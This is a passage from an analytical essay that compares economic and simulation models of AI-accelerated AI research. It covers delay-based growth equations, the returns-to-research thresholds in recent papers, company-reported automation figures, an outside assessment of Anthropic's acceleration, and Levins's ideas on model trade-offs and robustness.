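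Burtsev measures capability on a logarithmic scale. If all the quantities are constant and there is no delay, his equation has the same form as the one Davidson and his colleagues derived from Jones, with χ × a in place of λ and σ in place of β, and his R equals their r. Closure is a name for obstacles like those Lambert described, but the delay changes how the loop behaves.

The delay doesn't affect whether R is above 1, but it limits how fast the effects can grow, to a rate of at most

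ln R / τ

The effect of an improvement can multiply by at most R in each delay period. If R is 2 and the delay is six months, the effect can at most double every six months. Extra researchers and chips can bring growth closer to this limit, but they raise the limit only if they shorten the delay or increase R.

Burtsev ran the model with a six-month delay and several values of the gain. He placed artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad competence, halfway between today's capability and the limit of current research methods, and superintelligence 80% of the way to that limit. The peak values of R in the table follow from his formulas.

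| Gain (a) | Peak R | Years until AGI | Further years until superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | 0 | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 3 | 1.1 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 6 | 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 15 | 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

These scenarios are illustrations rather than forecasts, because Burtsev set the 24-year figure to fit surveys of experts and nobody has measured the gain. In the second row, R never comes close to 1, yet superintelligence arrives about 22 years earlier than it would without feedback. In all the scenarios R eventually falls towards zero, because Burtsev assumes a fixed limit to what current methods can achieve. A scientific breakthrough could raise that limit and start another burst of growth.

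He also shows that one company's R may not be enough to tell whether the loop can sustain itself. Suppose two companies each have an R of 0.7, and each also gains 0.4 from the other's discoveries. Neither could sustain the loop alone, but together they have an R of 1.1.

### What the delay changes in practice

Since few modellers ever took the infinity literally, removing it matters only if the delay also changes what happens earlier.

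Li and colleagues add a fixed delay to Jones's equation, so that the amount of AI labour depends on the software of a few months ago. They prove that with any such delay, capability can't become infinite in a finite time. If r is above 1, growth is still faster than exponential. With a three-month delay and an r of 1.39, the logarithm of capability eventually doubles about every 6.4 months, so a millionfold gain would become a trillionfold gain in that time. Software might reach its limits before growth settled into this pattern.

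Solving their equation for the earlier stages gives the times below. The calculation starts at a growth rate that would double capability in 4.5 months and assumes that AI labour stays at its initial level until the first delay has passed.

| Gain in capability | No delay | Three-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 times | 15.5 months | about 33 months |
| 1 million times | 16.6 months | about 43 months |
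| Infinite | 16.7 months | never |

The delay roughly doubles the time to the first thousandfold gain, but the second then takes about ten months instead of one. People who discovered a serious problem after the first gain would have most of a year to respond before the second.

This reassurance depends on the delay applying to all of the feedback. Li and colleagues point out that their proof doesn't cover systems that also have a feedback channel with no delay. An AI that improved its own tools while its successor was still training would come close to having such a channel. Ord replies that these quick loops would soon run out of gains on their own, which is plausible but untested for AI that can already do all the research.

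Ord also stresses that progress doesn't have to be singular, or even faster than exponential, to be dangerous. If AI made research ten times as fast, the curve would keep the same shape, but a decade of progress would happen every year. Safety research and governments might not keep up.

Ord suggests that governments consider requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining (the first and main stage of a model's training) and for later training on problems with checkable answers. These figures would be useful even to someone who thinks singular growth is impossible. In Burtsev's model, for example, cutting the delay from six months to two would triple the maximum rate at which improvements could build on one another.

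## Models tied to measurements of automated AI research

In 2026, AI companies began to publish figures on how much of their own research AI does. Two papers from that autumn examine whether we can use these figures to determine if the feedback loop is strong enough for progress to keep accelerating by itself.

### How strong the loop is now

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, by Tom Cunningham of METR and eight colleagues, starts from Jones's equation but separates algorithmic efficiency (A) from capability (C). Algorithmic efficiency rises when developers need less computing power to train a model of a given ability. Capability is what the trained models can do.

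Better algorithms then affect later research through two channels. They use up some of the easy discoveries, or occasionally open the way to new ones. They also produce more capable models, which help researchers find the next improvement. With human labour and computing power held fixed, progress accelerates by itself if

(effect of A on discovery) + (effect of A on C) × (effect of C on discovery) > 1

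Each effect is an elasticity. The effects along a loop multiply, so one weak effect, such as one limited by a shortage of computing power for experiments, weakens the whole loop.

To use data, Cunningham and his colleagues rearrange the condition into three factors:

returns to research × (effect of C on research effort) × (effect of A on C) > 1

They set the first factor, r, at 1 because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. For the third factor, they measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score. Past models suggest that tripling efficiency adds about seven points. Nobody has measured the second factor, so they calculate how large it would have to be.

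Suppose AI research triples efficiency, which raises capability by seven points. If r is 1, tripling efficiency again in the same time takes three times as much research effort. To keep up that pace, the seven points must make AI useful enough to triple research effort, or about 15% per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so switching to it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15% more productive.

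The actual gain seems to have been smaller. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Anthropic staff have since reported that Claude makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded. Cunningham and his colleagues conclude that the loops are "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration.

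They call this a rough calculation, and other reasonable inputs change the answer in either direction. Staff probably overestimate their gains, and their work is only part of what research needs. If labour has a weight of one third in research effort, as its share of spending suggests, making staff four times as productive multiplies total effort by only about 1.6, or 3% per point. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also lists an estimate that all software improvements together raise efficiency tenfold a year. Using that figure instead of threefold lowers the threshold from 15% to about 7%, so a gain of 9% would be enough.

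An average over 16 points can also hide a recent change. Suppose AI made staff 1.5 times as productive over the first ten points and four times as productive by the end of all 16. The average would still be 9% per point, but the last six points would have added about 16% each, just above the threshold.

Some evidence points to such a change. Anthropic compared Claude's decisions about what to do next in a research project with those of human researchers. Claude models from 2025 made the better decision half of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. In July, OpenAI said that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. A company probably wouldn't do this unless it found the coding useful, though the starting share may have been tiny.

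Other evidence suggests that AI quickly stops finding improvements. METR researchers used AI agents to try to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train as fast as possible. The agents found the first improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors were still making progress at a cost of about $2,500 for each 1% gain in speed.

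AI may also improve only the parts of training where it can easily check the results, and by Amdahl's law the other parts would then limit the gain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls the result a "growth spurt", in which progress speeds up and then stalls until AI can improve the other parts too.

The 15% threshold leaves out economic loops, in which revenue from AI pays for more chips and data. These loops take longer, but they add to the feedback, so progress could accelerate even if the software loop alone is too weak. A separate version of the model splits capability into skill at AI research and skill at everything else. In that version, as in Reed's argument, AI research can accelerate without the rest of the economy doing so.

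### First-year students and Alec Radford

Jones's equation counts research labour in a single unit, so enough weak researchers can always replace a strong one. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, points out that the equation implies enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. This is hard to believe, and it is equally hard to believe that enough copies of a weak AI could do the work of a much better one.

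Tadepalli therefore divides AI progress into two parts. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, written α (alpha). Efficiency, written ν (nu), is how much work AI does on those tasks with a given amount of computing power. Both depend on the level of AI technology, A:

1 − α = A^(−μ)

ν = c × A^η

The exponent μ (mu) determines how quickly the share of human-only tasks shrinks, and η (eta) determines how quickly AI labour gets cheaper. The tasks are complements, as in Davidson's 2023 simulation.

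The table shows why both parts matter. It uses Tadepalli's formula and central value for how well tasks substitute for one another, and gives total research output as a multiple of what the human staff could produce alone.

| Share of tasks AI can do | AI labour equal to 10 times the human staff | 100 times | 1,000 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4.3 | 5.5 | 5.8 |
| 90% | 11 | 68 | 207 |
| 99% | 11 | 101 | 959 |

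In the top row, a hundred times more AI labour raises output by only about a third, because people still have to do half of the tasks. In the first column, raising the automated share of tasks from 90% to 99% adds almost nothing to output, because the same AI labour has to cover more work.

A software explosion therefore needs both of these returns to be above 1:

efficiency returns = λη / β

capability returns = λμ / ((1 − σ)β)

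Here λ and β are defined as in Jones's equation, and σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks. The smaller of the two returns alone determines whether progress eventually accelerates.

To estimate the efficiency returns, Tadepalli combines four measures of how fast AI gets more efficient, giving half the weight to the falling cost of running models at a fixed test score. The combined estimate is that efficiency improves by a factor of about 2.5 a year. Staff at leading companies grew by a factor of about 2.4 a year, and the ratio of the two growth rates gives efficiency returns of 1.07.

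The capability returns take more steps:

1. METR's time horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023.
2. Software accounts for about 46% of this growth, and extra computing power for the rest.
3. The lengths of METR's tasks suggest that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the working hours that were left to people.
4. Because tasks are complements, reducing the human share relieves a bottleneck, which makes each reduction more valuable.

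The result is 3.45, well above the threshold. But the third step depends on only 15 tasks longer than four hours, none of them longer than 18.5 hours. If the calculation starts from tasks longer than one hour instead, the capability returns fall to about 1.4.

Tadepalli then ran the model 200,000 times with inputs drawn from wide ranges. Both returns were above 1 in 49% of the runs. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, and considers the comparison between the two returns more reliable. Efficiency was the lower of the two in 80% of runs, so it is more likely to be the bottleneck. Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for the other five inputs together.

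That rate is very hard to estimate. One of Tadepalli's four sources puts it at about 9% a year, because it counts only improvements that work equally well in small and large training runs. Another puts it at a factor of 3.2 a year. Used alone, the first estimate would give efficiency returns of 0.1 and the second 1.36. Tadepalli's calculation that a government could prevent an explosion by lowering the efficiency returns by about 6% is therefore far more precise than the data behind it.

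The model also leaves out computing power for experiments and assumes that AI never does every task. It would represent an AI that chose research directions better than any person only as more efficient, so it may overstate the importance of efficiency if superhuman judgement arrives first.

The two papers answer different questions. Cunningham and his colleagues estimate whether AI's help is enough now, and they find the loop too weak. Tadepalli calculates where current trends would lead once AI could do nearly all research tasks, and finds an explosion about as likely as not. Both findings could be right, since a loop that is too weak today could become strong enough later.

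### What companies count

Most of the figures AI companies publish are unusable in either paper's model because they measure different quantities from the ones the model needs. The table lists the main published figures and, for each, the nearest quantity in the two models.

| Published figure | Who measured it, and how | Nearest quantity in the models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude wrote over 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May 2026 | Anthropic, by counting code | None |
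| Anthropic merged about 8 times as much code per person per day as before 2025 | Anthropic, by counting code | Effect of capability on research effort, given strong assumptions |
| Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research in August 2026 | Anthropic, using its own models to rate 378 kinds of task, weighted by staff time | Share of tasks AI can do |
| Staff felt up to 12 times as productive in October 2026 | Anthropic, in informal polls | Effect of capability on research effort |
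| AI coding's share of OpenAI's research computing grew 100-fold | OpenAI, from internal data | AI labour's share of research spending |
| OpenAI reached its goal of an "automated research intern" in September 2026 | OpenAI, by its own measurements | Share of tasks AI can do |

Both code figures come from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The share of code that AI writes is a poor measure of research output, because AI makes it easy to write code that nobody would have bothered with before. One guess, from a post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, is that engineers might be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90% of their code.

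The amount of code is more informative, but only with further assumptions. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, assumed that each line is as valuable as before and calculated that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's output at Anthropic. Some of his colleagues disagree. Suppose a project needs a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of other work, and coding and the other work each used to take half of a researcher's time. Even if coding became instant, researchers could finish only twice as many projects, so they would merge only twice as much code. An eightfold rise would then mean that each project contains four times as much code as before.

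The share of research that Claude leads looks closest to Tadepalli's α, but it can't replace α directly because Anthropic publishes only totals, without the list of tasks or their individual ratings, and people still supervise the work. If one used the share anyway, its rise from 1% to 26% in six months would put the capability returns at about 0.8, below the threshold, instead of 3.45. The choice of measure could therefore reverse the conclusion about capability.

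OpenAI defines its research intern as a system that can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people direct it and set priorities. Help Net Security reported in September 2026 that people had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. The definition describes what AI can do at one moment, but takeoff models also need estimates of how quickly this ability changes and how much it adds to research.

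In *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (September 2026), the writer Ramez Naam argues that AI had become more capable but was not improving any faster. Even very useful AI need not cause a lasting acceleration. Suppose software efficiency and research effort both triple every year, and AI then doubles research effort once and never becomes more helpful. In the simplest version of Jones's equation, with λ and β both at 1, software improves twice as fast at first. A year later it is improving only 20% faster than before the doubling, because the easier discoveries have gone. Efficiency stays higher than it would have been, but its growth rate returns to normal.

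### An outside look at Anthropic

Data from inside Anthropic have since weakened Naam's case. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that Anthropic had set a warning threshold at the point where AI's help lets it make two years of progress in one. In August 2026, the company said publicly that it had not reached this threshold. Its private estimate was just below two years of progress per year, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR calculated 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. In a November review, METR called it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the threshold in July.

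METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic that autumn, interviewing employees and examining data on unreleased models. They published METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* in November. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports the main findings:

- Since October 2025, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast as before on the company's own version of the ECI. The 95% confidence interval is 1.5 to 2.8.
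- METR's overall judgement is that progress on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast, though it would not rule out 1.3 or 3 times.
- Faster growth in computing power did not cause the acceleration. METR guesses that AI's help accounts for about 80% of it.

These findings suggest that software progress has more than doubled in speed. Another study that Tadepalli cites attributes about half of past growth in such scores to software and half to computing power. If computing power kept contributing at its old pace, software progress must have been about 2.7 times as fast for total growth to be 1.9 times as fast. A single boost that faded as in the example above could not easily sustain this speed for a year, so AI's help has probably kept growing. Rodriguez reports that a burst of hiring or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but would not explain why it has lasted.

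The result still doesn't show a self-sustaining acceleration, because Anthropic was adding staff and chips. METR also compared the average pace before and after October 2025, which can't distinguish a one-time increase from the start of a continuing acceleration.

The size of the step also depends on the analysis. Reasonable alternative analyses give from 1.1 to 2.9 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), and the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. Infobae adds that progress may have been unusually slow in the comparison period and that the index favours tasks that are easy to check. The step may also have other causes. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found an earlier acceleration in three of four measures and attributed it to models that reason at length.

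In staff polls, employees said the newest model made them up to 12 times as productive, but the measured rate of improvement in the company's models only about doubled. METR considered the polls very weak evidence. A twelvefold rise in total research effort over 16 ECI points would have met Cunningham's threshold, but the newest models are further up the index, and faster employees still have to wait for experiments and other people's decisions.

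Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the decision in a statement quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He said that revealing what drives the speed-up would be commercially damaging and help other companies go faster. He also said that Anthropic would publish its own analysis.

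*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists some of the missing figures that companies could safely share, such as the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency and the shares of research spending that go to staff, experiments and running AI. None of these would tell a competitor how to build a better model. The list also includes a cheap survey asking research managers to estimate how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Their answers would still be guesses, but they would estimate a quantity that appears in the equations.

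## Moving between an abstract model and a concrete case

The table compares the eight cases so far. In each, later work or events supplied details that the original model or argument had left out.

| Case | Main quantity | What it left out | Detail added later | What changed | What survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2008 | Economic growth (Hanson), returns on self-improvement (Yudkowsky) | How engineers would build AI | Later AI development | Guesses about Cyc, brain emulations and cheap hardware failed | Neither man's general theory has clearly failed |
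| Ngo, Christiano and Yudkowsky, 2021 | AI's contribution to its own improvement | What could make this contribution jump | The role of culture in human evolution | Ngo found the comparison with chimpanzees less convincing | Christiano and Yudkowsky both expected acceleration |
| Davidson's simulation, 2023 | Effective compute | At first, AI's help with research | Investment, bottlenecks, AI's help, uncertain inputs | Takeoff went from about 8 years to 12, then 5, then 3 | A typical takeoff lasting years |
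| Software loop, 2025 | Returns to research, r | Computing power for experiments | How well extra AI researchers can replace it | An explosion looked plausible or almost impossible, depending on how one counts computing power | Progress accelerates only if research effort outgrows the difficulty of the next step |
| *AI 2027*, 2025 | Time horizon and research speed | Diminishing returns, computing power for experiments | Both of these, and a corrected bug | With median inputs, the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031 | A fast takeoff in some simulations |
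| Objections from laboratory practice, 2026 | Share of research that AI speeds up | The size of each friction | A check on which frictions past data already include | Several objections lost force | A fixed share of human work caps the speed-up |
| Growth equation with delays, 2026 | Capability | The time each round takes | Generation time | Infinity disappears unless rounds shrink towards zero | Growth can still outpace any exponential |
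| Measured automation, 2026 | How much better AI raises research effort | Most of what happens inside companies | METR's assessment of Anthropic | Progress there seemed to be about twice as fast | No proof of self-sustaining acceleration |

Added detail usually changed the dates but not the basic idea that better AI could speed up work on its successor, which all eight cases still allow. The dates moved in both directions, so a more realistic model does not necessarily predict a slower takeoff. Changes to a model's structure could also matter more than better numbers. When the *AI 2027* team rebuilt its forecast, the date moved by nearly five years, and about three of those years came from structural changes and the bug fix.

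Two details did overturn a result. Any fixed delay rules out infinite growth by a finite date. And if people must keep doing a fixed share of the research, the loop can't run away, no matter how high r is.

In other cases, detail made forecasts look better supported than they were. *AI 2027* gave ranges for most inputs, but a single figure for how much shorter each doubling is than the last. The date at which the curve reached infinity largely depended on that figure. The simulation in *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?* has only a few inputs, but a commenter pointed out that the paper explaining the estimates and the forecast was 40 pages long.

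### What a model has to give up

Biologists faced a similar problem sixty years ago. In *The Strategy of Model Building in Population Biology*, Levins (1966) thought a complete model of interacting species would need perhaps a hundred simultaneous equations with time lags and hundreds of parameters, many of which would each take a lifetime to measure. Even good computers could not solve the equations, and he thought a solution would mean nothing to anyone.

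Modellers therefore have to simplify, and Levins argued that they can't maximise generality, realism and precision at once. Many fishery biologists gave up generality to make accurate short-term predictions about particular populations. Physicists who moved into biology tended to give up realism, and wrote exact predator-prey equations that ignored time lags. Levins himself gave up precision. His models often specified only whether one quantity rises or falls with another, so they could predict the direction of a difference between tropical and temperate species, but not its size.

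Takeoff modellers make similar choices. *AI 2027* describes one imaginary company month by month, so it tells readers little about other ways events could go. The growth equation applies to almost any self-improving system but ignores training runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* doesn't assume that elasticities stay constant, and loses some precision as a result. Its condition can show whether progress is accelerating at a given moment, but not when AI will reach a given level.

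The biologist Steven Orzack and the philosopher Elliott Sober disputed this trade-off in 1993. They pointed out that one can often make a model more general just by adding a term. For example, the equation

dN/dt = rN

describes a population N that grows exponentially at a rate r (unrelated to the returns to research). The equation

dN/dt = rN + αN²

also covers crowding, which makes α negative, and it includes the simpler equation as the case where α is zero.

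Levins (1993), in *A Response to Orzack and Sober*, answered that a poor model can improve in every respect at once. The trade-off appears only when the easy improvements run out. Fixing the bug in the *AI 2027* code, for instance, improved the model without making it worse in any other respect. He also denied that zero is just another value of α, because if crowding slows growth even slightly, the population eventually levels off instead of growing forever. The two details that overturned takeoff results work the same way, because the simpler models had set the delay and the human share of research to exactly zero.

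Levins also explained how extra detail can make a model less realistic. A model in which plants need nutrients is correct, while one that lists only zinc and magnesium is more specific but implies that nitrogen doesn't matter. Similarly, a takeoff model with one rough term for all bottlenecks may be more realistic than one that tracks chips and researchers closely but omits training data.

### When several models agree

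Since every simplified model is partly false, Levins suggested comparing several that simplify in different ways. If they all lead to the same conclusion, it probably doesn't depend on any one simplification. In his words, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies". One of his examples was the claim that species in unpredictable environments evolve to live in a wider range of conditions. He found that it held in a model with two habitats, a model with a continuous range of habitats and a simple genetic model.

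Another claim that failed this test is that species that can multiply faster have smaller populations on average. This holds in a standard equation for population growth, because their numbers also crash faster after exceeding what the environment can support. Levins showed that adding a term for deaths from outside predators can reverse the result.

Weisberg's *Robustness Analysis* (2005) describes Orzack and Sober's objection that false models may agree only because they share an error. They argue that agreement guarantees a true conclusion only if we already know that at least one of the models is true, and people compare simplified models because they don't have a true one.

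Levins replied that he had meant models with a common core, which biologists either have reason to believe or want to test. The models differ in the parts that modellers add for convenience, so comparing them shows what follows from the core. Biologists still need observations to choose the core and to test its predictions.

Weisberg illustrates this with predators and prey. In the simplest equations, the numbers of both animals rise and fall in endless cycles, and a pesticide that kills both makes the prey more common relative to the predators. If a modeller adds a limit on how many prey the environment can support, the endless cycles disappear, but the pesticide still favours the prey. Weisberg concludes from comparing the models that if predators and prey control each other's numbers in this way, a general pesticide favours the prey, other things being equal. To apply this claim to real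 animals, biologists still need reason to think the condition holds and nothing else interferes.

Kuorikoski, Lehtinen and Marchionni (2012), in *Robustness analysis disclaimer*, add that robustness analysis is sensible only if the core assumptions are reasonably realistic. The convenient assumptions should also be wrong in different ways. They were replying to Odenbaugh and Alexandrova, who argue in *Buyer beware* (2011) that comparing models is a way to discover claims, not to confirm them. One of that paper's examples is a model of how forests change, whose creator had tested the effect of only one false assumption, that a new tree immediately replaces each dead one. Kuorikoski and colleagues agree that one such test is far from enough, but think confidence can grow as modellers test more assumptions.

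In takeoff models, infinite growth is like the endless cycles because it disappears when Ord adds a fixed delay. The threshold for acceleration is like the pesticide result. If AI does all the research, and each improvement adds more research effort than the next one requires, progress accelerates with or without a delay. This claim is also conditional, and nobody has yet shown that the condition holds.

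The models' agreement on this threshold is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent, because most of the recent ones use the same basic equation. Whitfill and Wu, Li and colleagues, and Tadepalli all add details to Jones's equation, and Burtsev's model takes the same form when there is no delay. Ho and Whitfill doubt that the equation still works when research effort grows a thousandfold. If they are right, all these models could be wrong for the same reason.

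The modellers are not very independent of each other either. Whitfill and Wu co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* with seven others, and the paper builds on work by Davidson and his colleagues. Ord thanks Davidson for helpful discussions. Collaboration helps people catch mistakes, but Kuorikoski and colleagues think a result gains more support when it is tested by people who didn't propose it, because they are likely to try different assumptions.

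Similar numbers can also give a false impression of independent support. Forethought put the chance that the software loop would accelerate at about 50%, and an explosion occurred in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. Both calculations use Jones's framework, and the 49% depends on how wide Tadepalli made the range for each input. METR's finding that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast adds more support, because it comes from test scores and would hold even if Jones's equation were wrong.

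### From model to case

Levins thought general models were necessary but not sufficient, because understanding requires relating the general to the particular. Someone who wants to apply a takeoff model to an actual laboratory can take six steps.

1. Name the question. Early geneticists assumed that the environment never changed. This was reasonable when they asked whether weak natural selection could change a species, but not when later biologists asked how species adapt to changing conditions. Holding computing power fixed is likewise more reasonable for a forecast of the next six months than for one of the next ten years.

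2. Tie each quantity to something observable. One measure of algorithmic efficiency in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* is how long it takes to train a model that predicts text as well as GPT-2. This fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. The measure is clear, but methods that help a small model may help a large one more or less.

3. Name one real path round the loop. AI might make training more efficient so that the next model arrives sooner, improve the software tools around an existing model, or design better chips. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* lists all three, and they take very different amounts of time. A summary number such as r can't show which path produced it. Levins had the same difficulty with "uncertainty", which in his models could come from changing conditions, patchy habitats or unproductive ones.

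4. Add one omitted factor at a time. Davidson did this in his 2023 report, so readers could see that some details lengthened takeoff and others shortened it. If he had added everything at once, they would have seen only the net fall.

5. Try another functional form. If two equations fit the same data but lead to different conclusions, the data have not settled the question, however precisely someone estimates the parameters.

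6. State where the model stops applying. Bacteriologists use the equation for unlimited growth to tell species apart, although no population grows forever. They apply it only to the phase in which bacteria multiply freely. For equations that reach infinity, Ord suggests treating the date of infinity as a sign that something missing from the model must take over before then.

### From case to model

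A modeller can also start from an actual case and decide what to leave out. A feature belongs in the model if changing it would affect how much research a better AI adds, how much work the next improvement takes, how long a round lasts or which tasks people still have to do. For example, a model can leave out whether an AI rewrites itself or trains a successor, but it should keep the months that training takes. When it isn't clear whether a feature matters, the modeller can calculate the forecast with and without it, a check similar to the tests in *Vet Abstractions*.

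The choice of case also affects what a modeller can conclude. Levins observed that biologists who want to study changing environments in the laboratory often vary the temperature, because humidity is harder to control. NanoGPT, the small language model that METR's agents tried to train faster, is similarly convenient. It is cheap to train and has a clear score, so METR could see roughly when the agents' progress levelled off. Most research at a leading company involves slower experiments and less obvious measures of success.

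A modeller who wants to generalise from NanoGPT should therefore look for the same levelling-off in projects that lack these conveniences. The modeller would also have to drop the specific cost at which progress levels off and conclude only that agents tend to run out of easy improvements.

### A coding assistant, worked both ways

As an illustration, suppose a typical project at an AI laboratory takes 100 working days, including 40 days of coding. If a new AI halves the coding time, the project takes 80 days and research runs 1.25 times as fast.

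To turn this case into a model, we can drop the programming language, the size of the team and the subject of the research. We keep the gain of 1.25 and assume that every doubling of AI efficiency brings another gain of the same size. We also need to know how much harder each doubling is than the last. If the next doubling needs w times as much work,

time for the next doubling = (w / 1.25) × time for the last one

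If w is 1.4, the next doubling takes 1.12 times as long as the last and the loop slows down, which corresponds to a p of about 0.84 in the growth equation. If w is 1.2, the next doubling takes 0.96 times as long and the loop speeds up, which corresponds to a p of about 1.06.

The usual threshold of r = 1 does not apply to this laboratory. It assumes that AI does all the research, so that doubling AI's efficiency doubles research effort. Here, a doubling makes research only a quarter faster, so r would have to be above 3.1 for the loop to speed up. A w of 1.4 corresponds to an r of about 2.1, so the loop slows down.

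In the laboratory, halving the coding time again would save only another 10 days, cutting the project from 80 days to 70, a gain of 1.14 instead of 1.25. Three gains of 1.25 would bring the project down to about 51 days, which is impossible while the other work still takes 60. The model's constant gain therefore assumes that AI soon starts to help with tasks other than coding.

The table shows how much this matters if the first doubling takes 12 months. The last row also assumes that three of those months go to a training run that AI can't shorten, and that every later doubling needs another run of the same length.

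| Assumptions | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 times the work, same gain each time | 12 months | 13.4 | 15.1 | 16.9 |
| 1.2 times the work, same gain each time | 12 months | 11.5 | 11.1 | 10.6 |
| 1.2 times the work, AI helps only with coding | 12 months | 11.5 | 12.1 | 13.5 |
| 1.2 times the work, same gain, three-month training run | 12 months | 11.6 | 11.3 | 11.0 |

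If AI helps only with coding, the loop speeds up once and then slows down, so someone who stopped measuring after the second doubling would wrongly conclude that it keeps speeding up. With the training run, the loop does keep speeding up, but no doubling can take less than three months.

The difference between a slowing loop and a quickening one also looks less dramatic over a fixed period. Ten doublings would take about 17.5 years under the assumptions in the first row and 8.4 years under those in the second.

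To replace the made-up numbers, a laboratory would have to measure:

- how much of a whole project's time goes on coding, and whether other work has to wait for it
- how much sooner teams finish complete projects with the new AI, ideally by giving the old and new versions to different teams at random
- whether the next AI brings an equally large gain, and how much of it comes from tasks other than coding
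- how many hours of research and how much computing power each successive doubling of efficiency takes.

Knowing the share of technical advances that AI produces would help with the third measurement. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* calls on companies to publish this figure, among others.

The measurements would need to be fairly accurate. With w at 1.2, the next doubling is quicker than the last only if coding takes more than a third of research time. If the true share were 30% instead of 40%, halving the coding time would make research only 1.18 times as fast, and the next doubling would take 2% longer than the last.
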